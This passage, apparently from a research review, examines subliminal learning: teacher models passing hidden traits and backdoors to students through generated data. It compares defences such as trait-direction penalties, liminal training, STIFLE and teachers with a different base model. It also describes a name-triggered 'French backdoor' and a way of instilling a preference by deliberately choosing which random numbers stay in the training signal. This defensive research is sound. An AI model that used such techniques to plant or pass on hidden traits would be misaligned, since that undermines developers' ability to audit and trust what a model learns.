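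*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. A backdoor planted openly in the text can need only a few hundred documents. Subliminal learning is therefore a more plausible danger from a teacher that writes most of the training set than from one small supplier among many.

### What each defence requires the overseer to know

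| Defence | What the overseer needs | Effect | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit movement in the trait direction (Liu and colleagues) | The trait, specified in advance | Malicious replies fell from 29.5% to 6.4%, and owl preference from 30.7% to 1.7% | Almost none for Qwen, about 4 points for Llama in the animal experiments |
| Limit early changes of any kind (Yanagisawa and colleagues) | A trusted base model | Average rise in the trait fell from 3.32 to 0.85 points | Mathematics gain of 22.2 points instead of 23.0 |
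| Find what a teacher's datasets have in common (Egan and colleagues) | Several varied datasets from one teacher, and the shared base model | Removed animal preferences in every task evaluated | Little or none at the right setting |
| Use a teacher from another base | The ancestry of both models | Owl preference of at most 2.1%, against 6.8% to 29.3% | A narrower choice of teachers |

Liu and colleagues track the student's drift during training by measuring the probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers. Training proceeds normally unless the drift leaves a narrow range, when they add a penalty proportional to the square of its distance from that range. The method is precise, but the overseer has to know which trait to look for, and the team leaves open whether longer training or a deliberate adversary could get around the fixed direction.

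Yanagisawa and colleagues' defence, liminal training, instead penalises any difference between the student's predictions and the base model's. The penalty has full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then fades to zero. Applying it late worked less well, because the student had already begun to acquire the trait. Llama lost 7.3 points, more than the average loss in the table. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a constant penalty of this general kind lowered task accuracy by about 12 points when it was strong enough to suppress malicious replies as well as the corridor did.

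Egan and colleagues try to discover an unknown trait. They train copies of the base model on different datasets from the same teacher and compare the changes in the weights. A skill should matter much more for some datasets than for others, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should produce a similar change each time. Their method, STIFLE, therefore looks for a direction in which the average change is large compared with its variance:

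û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

Here Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix that records how the changes vary between datasets.

Suppose the change has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 in the trait direction, and an average of 5 and a variance of 6.25 in a skill direction, and that the two directions are independent. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

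To test this, the researchers estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. They could also identify the trait by pushing the weights several times too far along the direction, which made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions. But the method always returns some direction, so an overseer still has to check whether that direction represents a trait. All the experiments used one model with 7 billion parameters and a trait that was always present.

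A backdoor might not meet that last condition. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is mostly harmless because the student will not inherit it reliably. The French backdoor may be a counterexample because it appears only with certain names. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that conditional traits have not yet been tested.

Choosing a teacher with a different base model requires no special training method. It may also happen by default when a weak teacher labels data for a stronger student, since models of different sizes cannot share starting weights. In the chess chain of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, every student was larger than its teacher. But the Gemini results show that a student can still pick up its teacher's habits when their starting weights differ, and a developer who buys data may not know which model wrote it.

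### Is inheritance a better criterion than accuracy?

Li and Cai judge a teacher by the errors its student inherits. For errors on the task, this criterion is better than label accuracy, at least for the linear students they analyse, but a developer cannot apply it without verified answers. In one of their examples, the same questions and labels fit two possible worlds, and the best mixture gives the first of two teachers five-eighths of the weight in one world and three-eighths in the other. The number of verified answers needed to choose the weights depends on how many comparisons between teachers remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. There are at most one fewer of these comparisons than there are teachers.

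However, the criterion does not cover subliminal learning. Li and Cai's analysis assumes that each question has one correct value, so two teachers who are always right produce identical labels and therefore identical students. But a written solution with ten sentences, each with two equally correct wordings, has 1,024 correct versions, and a teacher's trait can influence which one the teacher writes.

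A developer could remove much of that freedom by keeping only the final answer, such as a chess move or a multiple-choice letter. If each question has one correct answer and every answer kept is correct, the teacher can influence the data only through which questions remain. But the student would lose whatever it could have learned from the teacher's reasoning.

Even the choice of examples can give a model a trait. In a preliminary experiment in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher, and changed the models' stated favourite animal by excluding some of the numbers from the training signal. They chose the exclusions by calculating how each number would affect that preference, and the best choice varied between models and even between training runs. An ordinary trust filter is unlikely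 to make such a selection by accident, but somebody who controls the filter and knows the student could do it on purpose.

To include traits in the criterion, a developer would also have to test what the student does outside the task, and would need to know what to test. If someone had questioned the French-speaking students using only prompts without names, every answer would have been in English.
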